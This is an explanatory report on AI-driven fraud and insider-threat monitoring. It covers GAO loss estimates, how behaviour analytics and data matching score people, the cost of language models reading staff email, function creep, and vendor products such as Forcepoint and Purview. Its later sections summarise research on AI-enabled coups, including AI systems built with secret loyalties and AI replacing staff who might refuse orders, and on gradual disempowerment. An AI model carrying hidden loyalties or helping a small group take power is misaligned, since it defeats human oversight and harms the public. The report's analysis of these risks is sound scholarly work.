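# AI Monitoring Justified by Fraud and Insider Threats, and Who Gains Control

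## What AI monitoring for fraud and insider threats is

AI monitoring for fraud and insider threats uses software that learns patterns from data to watch employees, benefit claimants or other members of the public for signs of theft, deception, leaks or sabotage. Employers run it on office computers and networks, and government agencies use it to check benefit claims, tax returns and payments. Older systems applied fixed rules, such as sending an alert whenever anyone opened a restricted folder at night. Newer ones estimate what is usual for each person and flag departures from it, and some now also read messages and documents.

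Organisations mostly defend such monitoring with a security rationale, the need to prevent fraud, leaks, sabotage or other harm. Employers often worry about insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation, on purpose or by carelessness. For example, an engineer who has accepted a job with a competitor might spend the last week at work copying several hundred design files to a personal drive. A firewall would not prevent this, because the engineer is authorised to open the files.

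Benefits agencies worry about false claims. A claimant might say that she lives alone and has no income when she shares her flat with a partner who earns a steady wage. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives undeclared income and undeclared partners as typical examples of benefit fraud. It attributes the programmes' vulnerability to the very large number of payments, the complicated rules, and the reliance on facts that claimants report about themselves.

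### How large the losses are

The best-known estimate of fraud against a government comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated direct federal losses at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, roughly 3 to 7 percent of what the government committed to spend.

GAO estimated that amount with a Monte Carlo simulation rather than counting it. It collected records from 12 agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal spending commitments, and sorted fraud into three categories: cases that a court or administrative body had confirmed, cases that someone had detected but nobody had proved, and cases that nobody had noticed. Analysts set a range of plausible values for each category, and a computer repeatedly drew random values from those ranges, producing a different total each time. The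 published range covers the middle 90 percent of those totals. The estimate is weakest for unnoticed fraud, because data on it cannot exist. For that category, GAO tried several possible relationships between detected and undetected fraud, guided by earlier fraud studies, and it acknowledged that the true figure could lie outside the range.

The White House budget office (OMB) doubted the result. It argued that some spending, such as interest on the national debt, carries little or no risk of fraud, and that applying the top rate to the remaining spending gives implausibly high losses. GAO replied that its percentages hold only for the government as a whole, and that the upper end applies to high-risk periods like the pandemic. That reply is reasonable, but it also makes $521 billion a poor guide to an ordinary year. The data cover 2018 to 2022, and GAO warned against treating the estimate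 as a forecast. Its September 2026 blog post, *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*, nonetheless presents the range as what the government loses "each year".

Two other figures are easy to confuse with this one. GAO's *Tax Fraud*, also from September 2026, estimates tax fraud, which the 2024 estimate left out, at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025. An improper payment is a public payment that was wrong in amount, recipient or documentation, whether or not anyone committed fraud, so a clerk's typing error or a missing form can make a payment improper. The upper fraud estimate exceeds the improper-payment total, even though every fraudulent payment is improper, because agencies report improper payments for only some programmes and their reviewers check whether a document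 is present, not whether somebody forged it.

Estimates for single programmes are firmer. For pandemic unemployment insurance, GAO examined a statistical sample of payments and estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of everything paid out. Not all of the money goes to individual claimants. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026) describes the arrest in 2025 of more than 320 doctors, nurses and pharmacists over schemes worth an estimated $14.6 billion. A government-wide loss figure is a reason to act against fraud in general, but it can't show how much of the loss closer monitoring of any one group would prevent.

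Many of the figures on insider threats come from companies that sell monitoring software. The UK Home Office, which has no such commercial interest, commissioned *Economic Crime Survey 2024*, for which Shah, Cleary and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,477 businesses and weighted the answers to represent all UK firms with employees. In the previous year, 27 percent had experienced fraud or attempted fraud, and two-thirds of those did not know who was behind the latest incident. Among the third who did know, 6 percent named employees, a category that included former and fake ones. In medium and large firms, that share was 23 percent. Of all the firms that had experienced fraud or attempted fraud, about 2 percent could attribute the latest incident to an employee. The true share is probably higher, because the survey could only capture fraud that firms had noticed, and employees who know the controls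 are well placed to avoid detection.

Insider fraud may be a small part of all fraud and still be ruinous where it happens. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. The median loss was $104,000, and the fraud typically lasted 12 months before anyone found out. Because the report covers only investigated cases, it can't be used to work out how common such fraud is. The often repeated claim that organisations lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud is the examiners' own estimate.

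In the ACFE cases, victims that had proactive data monitoring lost roughly half as much as those without it and caught the fraud in roughly half the time. This counts in favour of monitoring, though firms that buy such tools may well be better run in other ways. Yet tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. In the Home Office survey, only 1 percent of victims said fraud-detection software had uncovered the latest incident, though most of the firms were small and probably few owned any. If monitoring made staff less willing to speak up, an employer could lose its best way of detecting fraud and gain a less effective one.

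### From log to alert

Most office monitoring uses two kinds of software. User activity monitoring records what a person does on an organisation's devices and networks. Behaviour analytics learns a person's or group's usual activity and flags departures from it. The example of the engineer with the design files shows how the two work together.

The system first collects logs: sign-ins, files opened, files copied, emails sent, websites visited, devices plugged in. From some weeks of these it works out a baseline. Suppose the engineer copies 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the daily swing) of 15. On the last Thursday the count is 400. A simple way to measure the anomaly is to subtract the average from the day's count and divide by the standard deviation:

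(400 − 40) / 15 = 24

A result above about 3 is rare for most people, so 24 is highly unusual. Commercial systems use more elaborate models, and many also compare a person with colleagues in the same job, but the reasoning is much the same.

One unusual day proves little, so the software combines it with other signals into a risk score, a number used to rank people or transactions by their estimated likelihood of wrongdoing. In a hypothetical scheme, the volume of copying might add 40 points, the use of a personal drive 25, and a resignation on file 20, for a total of 85. If the employer has set the alert threshold at 70, the system raises an alert.

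Somebody chose those weights and that threshold. With a lower threshold, the system catches more thieves but also flags more innocent people and legitimate transactions, which are called false positives. How many more depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that is actually guilty. Where thieves are very rare, even a good detector can flag mostly innocent people. Audits measure how often this happens in practice.

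A person reviews the activity only after the system raises an alert. Microsoft's documentation for its insider-risk product, which includes a ready-made policy for departing staff, describes the usual sequence. A reviewer sees the alert and either dismisses it or opens a case. In the case file, the reviewer can go through a timeline of the person's activity and read the files and emails connected with the alert. The reviewer may then close the case with a reminder about company policy or hand the evidence to the legal team.

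The judgement at this stage is hard because very different actions can leave the same record in a log. The engineer may have taken the designs, but the 400 files may also have been payslips and family photographs built up over nine years, or a handover archive that a manager had asked for. The software measured how unusual the copying was, so an investigator still has to find out why it happened.

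The monitoring system collects data on everyone in the firm and scores them every working day, but investigators only ever review a handful of people. The logs remain after an alert is closed. In *Mapping Risks to Policy Mitigations for Enterprise Surveillance*, Paes (2026) argues that data protection laws such as Europe's GDPR give consumers robust protection but leave it unclear how much privacy employees can expect under constant, mandatory monitoring.

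### Data matching in benefit programmes

Benefit agencies rely more on data matching, which compares records held by different bodies to find people whose entries conflict or coincide. To check the claimant who reported living alone with no income, for example, the agency obtains a second set of records, such as wages reported by employers to the tax authority, and links them to its own by identity number or by name and date of birth. A program then looks for contradictions, such as a wage in a month for which the claimant declared none, or a second adult registered at the address. A caseworker asks for an explanation and decides whether to stop the payment, reclaim money or refer the case for prosecution.

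A contradiction can be innocent here too. The job may have ended before the claim began, the registered partner may have moved out without telling anyone, or the program may have combined the records of two people with the same name.

Agencies can match data before or after they pay. The OECD considers prevention cheaper than "pay-and-chase", which means paying first and pursuing the money later. In the United States, the Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check recipients against several sources, including lists of companies barred from government business. Some agencies also use behaviour analytics. According to GAO, the federal health insurance agency runs predictive models that flag medical providers whose billing patterns suggest fraud.

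Matching requires shared data, so the security rationale is also an argument for joining databases that agencies had kept apart. President Trump's March 2026 order against benefit fraud created a task force whose priorities include more data sharing between federal agencies, states and law enforcement. The Congressional Research Service supports the case for checking eligibility before payment, because relying on applicants' own word contributed directly to the pandemic losses. It also notes that some of this data sharing may need new legislation.

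### What language models add

The systems described so far mainly count events and compare fields in a table, and they handle text poorly. A keyword filter that looks for "customer list" flags both "I'm taking the customer list with me" and "please bring the customer list to the meeting". A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can usually tell the two apart. It can usually also interpret documents attached to a benefit claim, such as a tenancy agreement, a doctor's letter or a bank statement.

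The amount of material AI can review may matter more than its skill at reviewing it. Employers have long stored far more email than people had time to read, which kept most of it from scrutiny, but a model can go through all of it.

A language model connected to an organization's logs can also answer plain-language questions about a person. Investigators once had to know which logs to search and how to write the query. With the model, a manager could ask whom an employee had talked to about leaving since March and get a paragraph back in seconds. The paragraph may be wrong or omit context, such as a joke that explains a message, and a busy manager may never open the original.

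The third use is triage, in which a model prioritises some incoming alerts and sets others aside before a person has seen any of them. Microsoft's documentation already mentions a "Triage Agent" dashboard next to the ordinary list of alerts. Triage could spare innocent people an investigation, but it also moves part of the judgement from people to software.

Public evidence on how widely organisations use these functions is thin. In a 2024 OECD survey of 59 anti-corruption agencies, audit offices and similar bodies, about half were exploring generative AI but not using it in their work, and most of the projects under way were pilots. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as a description of current use. Fraudsters can use the same tools, and GAO points to AI-made images that help people falsify documents and fake audio used for impersonation.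 This gives agencies a sound reason to want better detection.

### The risks in dispute

Few critics deny that fraud and leaks do harm. Their objections concern what else monitoring does, and three terms recur in them.

Function creep, also called mission creep, is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original ones. An example would be if the engineer's employer installed file logging to catch theft and later used the logs to decide who works too slowly. Another is using benefit records to locate people for reasons unrelated to benefits. The term applies whether or not the change of purpose is wrong, and some such uses are lawful and some are popular.

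A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or action because they fear being watched or punished. An employee might not email a colleague about joining a union, or an eligible family might not apply for help. Deterring theft doesn't count as a chilling effect because it is the purpose of monitoring. Chilling effects are hard to study because researchers have to detect things people did not do.

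Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people control important decisions and fewer others can check them. Large-scale monitoring used to require many investigators, any of whom could refuse an order or talk to a journalist. If software does most of the reading and sorting, a small group might be able to run the monitoring without them. Whether that is happening, or is likely to, depends on who can change the thresholds, search the records and see the audit trail.

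The evidence therefore has to show whether systems introduced to stop fraud and leaks end up serving other purposes, and how much, if at all, they deter people from lawful speech and action. It also has to show who controls these systems and whether more capable AI would put that control in fewer hands.

Different kinds of evidence suit different questions. Theory can explain why monitoring might spread, but not how often it does. A software manual is good evidence of what an employer can record, but not of what any particular employer does record. Court files and press investigations can establish that a specific misuse took place, though they rarely cover proper use or misuse that goes unnoticed. Audits can measure error when an outsider gets access to the data. Experiments can isolate the effect of monitoring by comparing people who are monitored with people who aren't, usually over a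 short period and with little at stake. Surveys and population studies capture ordinary life but lack that controlled comparison, so a fall in political speech after a new surveillance programme may have some other cause. Contracts and laws identify who is formally in charge of a system, but someone else may be running the searches.

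## Theories of why monitoring spreads and shifts power

People who call a change "function creep" are usually complaining about it, which makes the term hard to use as a measure. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021), a Dutch scholar of technology law, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had yet written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defined it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

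On that definition, the change must alter the system's purpose so gradually that people take it for more of the same. If the employer that logs file copying to catch theft starts to log printing too, the system grows but its purpose stays the same. If managers gradually start checking the logs before they decide on bonuses, without an announced policy, the system also becomes a tool for judging performance. Koops thinks the label is useful in such cases because it prompts a debate that people skipped while the change looked small. The everyday meaning also includes openly announced changes. It is easier to study because researchers can compare a system's stated purpose with its later uses without establishing what anyone noticed.

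An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objects that such definitions treat creep as an exception, when repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally work because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. The essay is persuasive about what is technically possible, and it raises the good question of why some systems keep to their original purpose. But calling all reuse normal doesn't explain why one agency reuses its data within a year and another never does. Explaining that difference requires mechanisms that can be stronger in one place than in another.

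### Why systems outgrow their purpose

The sociologist Gary Marx (1989) used the phrase "surveillance creep" in *Now the Techno-Snoopers Want to Get Into Our Genes*, a newspaper article about police DNA databases, to describe intrusive technology that is introduced for a limited purpose and silently spreads beyond it. Drug tests had spread from nuclear power plants to bank tellers and school pupils. The FBI's criminal records, built to fight crime, were used mostly to check job applicants. Marx attributed the spread to falling unit costs, precedent, lobbying and the appeal of surveillance as an insurance policy.

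The best-developed argument is that once an organisation has paid to collect data, using it for another purpose costs little. Gilliom and Monahan (2013) give the examples of email and parking-garage systems, which employers install for other reasons and can then use to watch staff. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, showed that low cost can change a political outcome even if nobody's opinion of surveillance changes.

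Volokh imagines a city that is considering video cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras. Another fifth, the moderates, would accept cameras if the police wiped the tapes quickly and used no face recognition. The remaining three-fifths want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. But 30 percent of the people in each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. If the city first votes on the full system, the proposal gets 42 percent (70 percent of 60) and fails. If it first votes on the limited system, the proposal gets the same 42 percent plus 14 percent from the moderates, and passes with 56. A few years later, with the cameras already paid for, a proposal to keep the tapes and add face recognition at no extra cost passes with 60 percent. The moderates who voted for the limited system have helped bring about the result they liked least.

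Benefit fraud systems have similar costs. Linking wage records to benefit records is slow and expensive, but running another query on the linked records is not. Volokh describes two other ways an existing programme can make later measures easier. Officials learn from a limited programme how to run a larger one, and a database can give them new legal grounds for a search. For example, a gun register might justify searching the homes of registered owners.

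The camera numbers are invented, so they show only that such a slide is possible, not that it is common. Volokh also describes conditions that would prevent it. If 30 percent of voters want no cameras, 40 percent want limited ones and 30 percent want the full system, and nobody changes position once the money is spent, the moderates can vote cameras in and then vote down the expansion. A constitutional ban on the larger system would also prevent the slide, as would equipment that is very expensive to convert. The cost theory would be weakened if organisations that already held rich, linked data reused it no more often than organisations that had to start from nothing.

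Vague wording makes monitoring even easier to reuse, because nobody has to propose a new purpose when the old wording seems to cover the new case. An insider-threat programme looks for people who might "harm" the organisation, and a manager can sincerely believe that an employee who complains to a newspaper is doing harm. "Risk" can expand from theft to bad publicity or resignation. "Abuse" of a benefit can mean a forged payslip or an honest claim that an official thinks is undeserved.

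Privacy SOS, a campaign website, says that American fusion centres, which pool surveillance information, began as a tool against terrorism and soon adopted an "all crimes" and "all hazards" mission. Because the centres' own slogans made this change explicit, it fits the everyday meaning of function creep better than Koops's. If vague wording encourages expansion, systems with a closed list of offences should expand less than systems aimed at "risk". Evidence against this idea would be that both kinds expanded equally, or that reviewers regularly rejected cases that stretched the definition.

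Precedent works through what people are used to. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) is a law review article about intrusions too small for courts to address, such as a doorbell camera or a sensor in a watch. It argues that privacy rules take their thresholds from social norms, and that people can get used to being observed. Each small intrusion then makes the next one seem normal, and legal protection weakens without any legislator voting to weaken it. The claim that people get used to monitoring would look wrong if employees who had lived with it for years objected to new forms as strongly as newcomers did. Quiet acceptance is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, since people may also stop objecting because they have given up.

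Officials also face lopsided blame. A fraud investigator who misses a large theft may have to explain it to a minister or a board, while one who investigates an innocent person often hears nothing more about it. Let *p* be the chance that a person is a real threat, *M* the blame that an official expects for missing a threat, and *N* the blame for a needless investigation. Investigating is the safer choice for the official whenever

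*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently *p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

If missing a guilty person is 999 times as bad for an official as a needless investigation, the official does best to investigate anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of guilt. The 999 is made up, but any official who fears a miss more than a false alarm has reason to investigate some people who are probably innocent. The harm to those people affects the decision only to the extent that it comes back to the official through a complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. Emergencies push officials further towards investigating. In his work on the ethics of surveillance, Marx warns that people may exploit fear during a crisis and that exceptional measures may become normal.

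Agencies can also be blamed for monitoring too much. According to Marx's 1989 article, domestic national-security investigations fell from thousands to fewer than 50 a year after Watergate and the exposure of COINTELPRO, the FBI's programme against domestic political groups. If agencies generally cut back after wrongful accusations as readily as they expand after missed threats, unequal blame for these two errors would not explain much of the spread of monitoring. Marx considered such restraint the exception, but he gave no count of cases on either side.

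Vendors have a plainer motive, because a company that charges by the user or by the module earns more when a customer monitors more people for more reasons. *Your Papers Please* (Marx, 2012) describes efforts to build a "myth of surveillance" by stirring up fears that favour a technical fix and exaggerating how well the fix works. Vendors may still cause little of the spread, since they may be selling what managers already want. Comparing commercial systems with those that agencies build themselves would help test this. If the in-house systems expanded just as fast, or if customers mostly left the extra functions switched off, vendor pressure would be a minor cause.

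By 2012 Marx had also added terms that make the theory less one-sided. "Surveillance constriction" occurs when a new, unregulated tactic is later limited or even banned. "Surveillance slack" is the gap between what a technology could do and how far people actually apply it. A large gap that lasts for many years counts against the view that capability alone drives use. Marx's 1989 forecast has proved partly right. He imagined compulsory DNA collection spreading from violent criminals to others in contact with the criminal justice system and finally to everyone. American police later collected DNA from people who had been arrested but not yet convicted, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice for serious offences in 2013, but no American police database covers the whole population.

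### What it costs to read everything

Cheap reuse of data matters more when the data are in ordinary language, because until recently a person had to read them.

If a firm's 10,000 staff each send 40 messages a day, there are 400,000 messages to review. A reviewer who reads 200 an hour would get through 1,600 in an eight-hour day, so the firm would need 250 full-time reviewers, one for every 40 employees. At an assumed $30 an hour including overheads, they would cost $60,000 a day, which hardly any employer would pay to read staff email.

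Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. If a typical message is 150 tokens long, the day's messages total 60 million tokens. Prices differ widely between models and change often. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, had a list price of $1 per million input tokens. At that rate the firm would pay $60 a day, which is a thousandth of the cost of the reviewers and a little over half a cent per employee. A model ten times as expensive would cost $600 a day.

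The actual bill would be higher. If the firm sent each message separately with 400 tokens of instructions, and the model wrote a 20-token verdict on each, the firm would pay about $260 at Haiku's prices. Somebody should also check the results. If the model flagged 1 message in 100, people would have 4,000 messages to read, which would take 20 hours and cost $600 at the same wage. The human check would be the most expensive part of the system, so a manager who wanted to save money would have a reason to cut it.

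The cost of monitoring employees for a second purpose has fallen even more than the cost of monitoring them for the first. Human reviewers looking for stolen designs would have to read everything again to find out who was unhappy with the chief executive, but a firm using a model can add a sentence to the instructions. Some such searches would be illegal in many countries, and the calculation leaves out set-up, storage and legal advice. The cost of reading can no longer explain why an employer holds back, though this doesn't show that any firm runs such searches.

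### From monitoring to concentrated power

Nobody runs a government or a large company alone. A president needs officials to draft orders and police to carry them out, and a chief executive needs engineers, accountants and lawyers. Any of them can refuse, talk to a journalist or organise their colleagues. This limits what a leader can do, even though it isn't among the checks and balances listed in a constitution.

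The argument that monitoring concentrates power starts from leaders' dependence on the people who work for them. Monitoring who people write to, which documents they open or the tone of their messages can reveal who is likely to resist before they have done anything. A leader can then transfer, dismiss or frighten them. If AI also does part of the staff's work, the leader needs fewer people, and those who remain know they are replaceable.

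A toy model helps to separate the two effects. Suppose that an improper order needs the cooperation of *n* people, and that each of them independently has a probability *q* of refusing or exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 100 people each have a 2 percent chance of resisting, the order meets resistance 87 percent of the time. If monitoring scares people enough to halve *q*, this falls to 63 percent. If AI replaces 90 of the 100 and *q* stays at 2 percent, it falls to 18 percent. With both changes, it is about 10 percent. In this example, replacing people reduces resistance far more than monitoring them does. However, the model probably understates the effect of monitoring because it assumes people act independently. In reality, a first refusal can encourage others, so monitoring is more useful to a leader who can find the first person early.

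Infiltration served the same purpose long before AI. In the 1960s Marx belonged to the Congress of Racial Equality, a non-violent civil rights group, whose treasurer disappeared with its money. She and several other disruptive members turned out to be police agents. Infiltration required an agent inside each group, whereas an organisation that already holds its members' messages would only have to search them.

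*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, is the most explicit account of how AI might help a small group take power. They note that coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then adopt. Or a few people at an AI developer or in a government might have sole access to the strongest capabilities, such as weapons design or hacking. Staff monitoring, which is not central to their argument, matters most during the transition, while a leader still needs people and has to find out which of them would object.

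This worry applies naturally to AI developers, some of which have already hunted for leakers among their own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen when a company uses its most advanced systems internally before the public knows of them. It suggests that AI which speeds up AI research could let a company build up power without constraint or detection, which could gradually or suddenly disrupt democratic institutions. A leak might be the only way for outsiders to learn what was happening in such a company, so a very effective leak-prevention programme would protect trade secrets but also remove the public's warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among its "grand challenges". It recommends spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries,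 and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern without assuming a plot. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and thought to function. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has to keep those citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to represent them. Competition would push each firm and agency to hand more tasks to AI, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

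The main question is whether people keep their influence once institutions no longer need their work. Pensioners offer some reason for optimism, since governments still court them even though most have stopped working. They have votes, savings and working relatives. But Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate controls such as voting to weaken as well when human participation matters less, partly because AI would give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. Every state so far has depended on human labour, so history can't settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that, unlike in a coup, much of the power would pass to the AI systems, leaving the executives who bought them with less control too.

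*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, tracing each from conception to current use. They include live facial recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands and a policing platform in China. The features that enable authoritarian practices appeared in democracies and autocracies alike, in different combinations, although the researchers had expected them to vary strongly with the type of regime. These features included administrative data that officials repurposed for law enforcement and political punishment, and users who failed to follow the rules meant to keep a human in charge. Systems could enable authoritarian practices without central control. Where many bodies shared a system, each could leave responsibility to the others, and the system became entrenched. Because the researchers chose their cases partly for being surveillance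 or predictive policing systems, the comparison can show how AI systems come to enable abuse, but not what share of them do.

The argument could fail in several ways. People who know that an employer reads their email can move to private phones, and Marx lists avoidance, masking and distortion among the ways people resist surveillance. Frightened staff may also stop passing on bad news, including tips about fraud, which leaves a leader worse informed. AI systems that replace staff might refuse improper orders if their developers trained them to, which is one of the safeguards Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose.

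### When extensive surveillance might be justified

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case that a society might need far more surveillance than exists today. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He gives the example of a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

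In such a world, a government can't restrict materials that are in every home, and it can't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could. That is more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion, and each might destroy a city. The remaining option is what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. He sketches an extreme version where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers review the suspicious cases. He calculates that this would cost around $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

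Bostrom concludes only that there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He deliberately leaves most of the drawbacks aside, but notes that better social control could help despots protect themselves against rebellion.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to Bostrom that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development isn't guaranteed to continue. The first point weakens his argument only a little, because the argument needs only a tiny minority of such people. The second is stronger. If governments can slow or avoid the most dangerous research, they have an alternative to watching everyone, although they would have to agree on it and some would be tempted to cheat. Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop, if the state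 used it oppressively and drove people to extremes.

Even if Bostrom is right, his argument gives little support to monitoring for fraud, because it depends on irreparable harm that a single person can cause. A firm can usually survive the theft of $104,000, the median loss in the fraud examiners' cases, and an agency can try to recover a false benefit claim. The argument applies better to a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens, where one insider might do irreparable damage. There it would justify closely monitoring the few people with access to particular materials, a much narrower practice than scoring every office worker.

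Bostrom's cost estimate also illustrates how surveillance spreads. He suggests the tags would plausibly save money overall because they would be so useful in ordinary law enforcement. A government that introduced them to prevent mass murder would therefore come to depend financially on using them against crimes like shoplifting.

### Monitoring that restrains the powerful

Surveillance can also weaken people at the top. Bribery has no obvious victim to report it, and Marx came to accept covert methods partly because hidden video could catch a congressman taking money. He thought failing to use surveillance could be as irresponsible as misusing it. Reusing data can also help the people in the records, since the matching that finds false benefit claims can find people who have never claimed a benefit they are entitled to.

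The same applies to AI systems. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies set levels of access to their strongest internal models and create dedicated bodies to oversee their use through technical monitoring and human review. An audit log, an automatic record of who searched for what, can show that a minister's aide looked up a political rival or that an executive read the messages of an employee who had complained. In this arrangement, more monitoring makes power less concentrated because improper orders are harder to hide.

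The log works only if someone outside the leader's control reads it. A chief executive who appoints the reviewers, or who can delete entries, has little to fear from it. Sania and colleagues call accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards". They found that centralised systems under executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Marx suggests a broader measure that compares, over time, how much governments and large organisations must reveal about themselves with how much they demand from citizens. A fraud programme that examines claimants' bank accounts but publishes nothing about its own errors would do badly on this measure.

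A further objection concerns the last step of the argument about power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to permanent disempowerment into three stages: people hand consequential authority to AI, gradually lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic means of regaining it. Evidence for one stage does not prove the next, because people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule them, replace the system or change the institution that runs it.

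This is a fair demand, and it applies to concentration in human hands too. A firm that gives three executives control over all staff data has concentrated power, but a court, a new owner or an election that changes the law could undo it. The cut in FBI investigations after COINTELPRO was one such reversal. But the possibility of reversal is a poor reason to wait, because exposing wrongdoing often depends on people who leak, journalists who publish and officials who cooperate with an inquiry, and monitoring would make these people easier to find.

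### Predictions that evidence can test

The competing explanations of function creep imply different timing. If cost is the main driver, new uses should appear soon after an organisation links its databases or acquires cheap analysis, regardless of what has been in the news. If blame is the main driver, expansion should follow missed frauds and leaks. Comparing agencies that have similar technology but different laws would show how well legal limits prevent creep. If strictly regulated agencies reuse their data as often as the others, critics who regard creep as inevitable would have a strong case.

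If monitoring has a chilling effect, monitored people should send fewer complaints, tips and union messages, even where these are legal and the underlying problems are just as common. Researchers could test this by comparing offices at an employer that introduced monitoring in some before others. The effect on protest is harder to test because governments tend to buy surveillance where they already expect unrest. Research on facial recognition and protest in China faces the same problem.

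If monitoring concentrates power, the effect should be visible in who is exempt and who can object. Monitoring that served security alone would cover senior executives and system administrators at least as closely as junior staff, since they can do more damage. The power theory would be supported if leaders were exempt, if the number of people needed to approve a search kept falling, or if critics of management were investigated more often than colleagues with similar access and behaviour. It would be weakened if outside reviewers regularly blocked searches by those in charge.

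Researchers could test the separate question of whether more capable AI makes things worse by comparing organisations that use AI to replace investigators with those that give investigators better tools. If replacement is what matters, as the toy model suggests, refusals and leaks should become rarer in the first group even when both groups monitor equally closely. Permanence is the hardest claim to test, because nobody can observe it in advance. But researchers can observe whether courts, legislatures and workforces that try to switch off a monitoring system still succeed, and whether it takes them longer each time.

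## Software documentation: what employers can monitor

Employers rarely let outsiders see how they monitor staff, but the companies that sell monitoring software have to explain their products to customers. Most of their manuals, training videos and sales presentations are public. Researchers can use these to work out what data a product collects, what it does with the data, and which features are on by default.

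Software documentation includes the maker's advice on how to use the product, but an employer may ignore the advice or never switch on most of the features. Surveys give a better idea of how many workers employers monitor. Vendors also have reason to exaggerate, and their pages go out of date. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents*, a training unit, teaches customers to instruct its alert-sorting agent in plain English, for example to focus on people who shared confidential designs after handing in their notice. But according to Microsoft's reference guide, only a different product accepts such instructions, and Microsoft (2025) had already announced that it was temporarily disabling them in the insider-risk version. The product may therefore lack a feature that the training unit teaches customers to use.

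### The 2024 study of Forcepoint and Microsoft

In *Employees as Risks*, Christl (2024) applied this method to products from Microsoft and the American security company Forcepoint. Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, published the study with funding from the city's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees.

Forcepoint's behaviour analytics could draw on sign-ins, files, web searches, emails, chats, phone calls, door-badge records and performance reviews. It gave investigators a ranked list of the employees who had looked most suspicious over the previous 24 hours. Some of the models behind the ranking did ordinary security work, such as detecting malware or unusual data transfers. Others, under the heading "negative workplace behavior", checked for signs that someone was short of money, wanted to leave, was talking to fewer colleagues than before or spending a lot of time on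 things unrelated to work. Forcepoint recommended covering all employees.

It also offered a model for whistleblowing, based on contact with media websites combined with signs of willingness to leak. Forcepoint grouped this model with corporate espionage. In a 2017 presentation, its examples of insider threats ranged from "disgruntled employees" who had just argued with their manager to "internal activists" passing material to the press. A company has good reason to stop an engineer from selling designs to a competitor, but an employee who shows a reporter evidence of a crime may be acting lawfully. A model based on media contact can't distinguish leaks that expose wrongdoing from those that don't.

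One of Forcepoint's promotional videos makes a better case for the product. In it, an airport employee searches for ways to get drugs through security, tries to enter an area where his badge doesn't work, and emails an outside address about a "debt" and a "package". Any one of these might be innocent, but together they deserve a closer look. An investigator with only the door records would probably have missed the pattern.

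The FBI has bought similar software, but Forcepoint also sold its monitoring tools to hospitals, airlines and retailers. The study describes Forcepoint's products up to late 2023, when the company sold its government business. The buyer renamed that business Everfox, and by August 2024 Everfox, rather than Forcepoint, appeared to be selling the behaviour analytics.

Microsoft's equivalent is Purview, a set of tools for Microsoft 365, the office software many employers already have. One part scores what people do with files and devices. Another, Communication Compliance, scans emails, chats and meeting transcripts, and with extra software can also scan WhatsApp and Signal messages. Christl found ready-made classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for data leaks, sabotage, bribery and money laundering, but also for harassment and profanity. The law requires some of this monitoring,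 particularly in finance, but Microsoft went further and recommended that most organisations scan all their staff's communications for harassment or discrimination.

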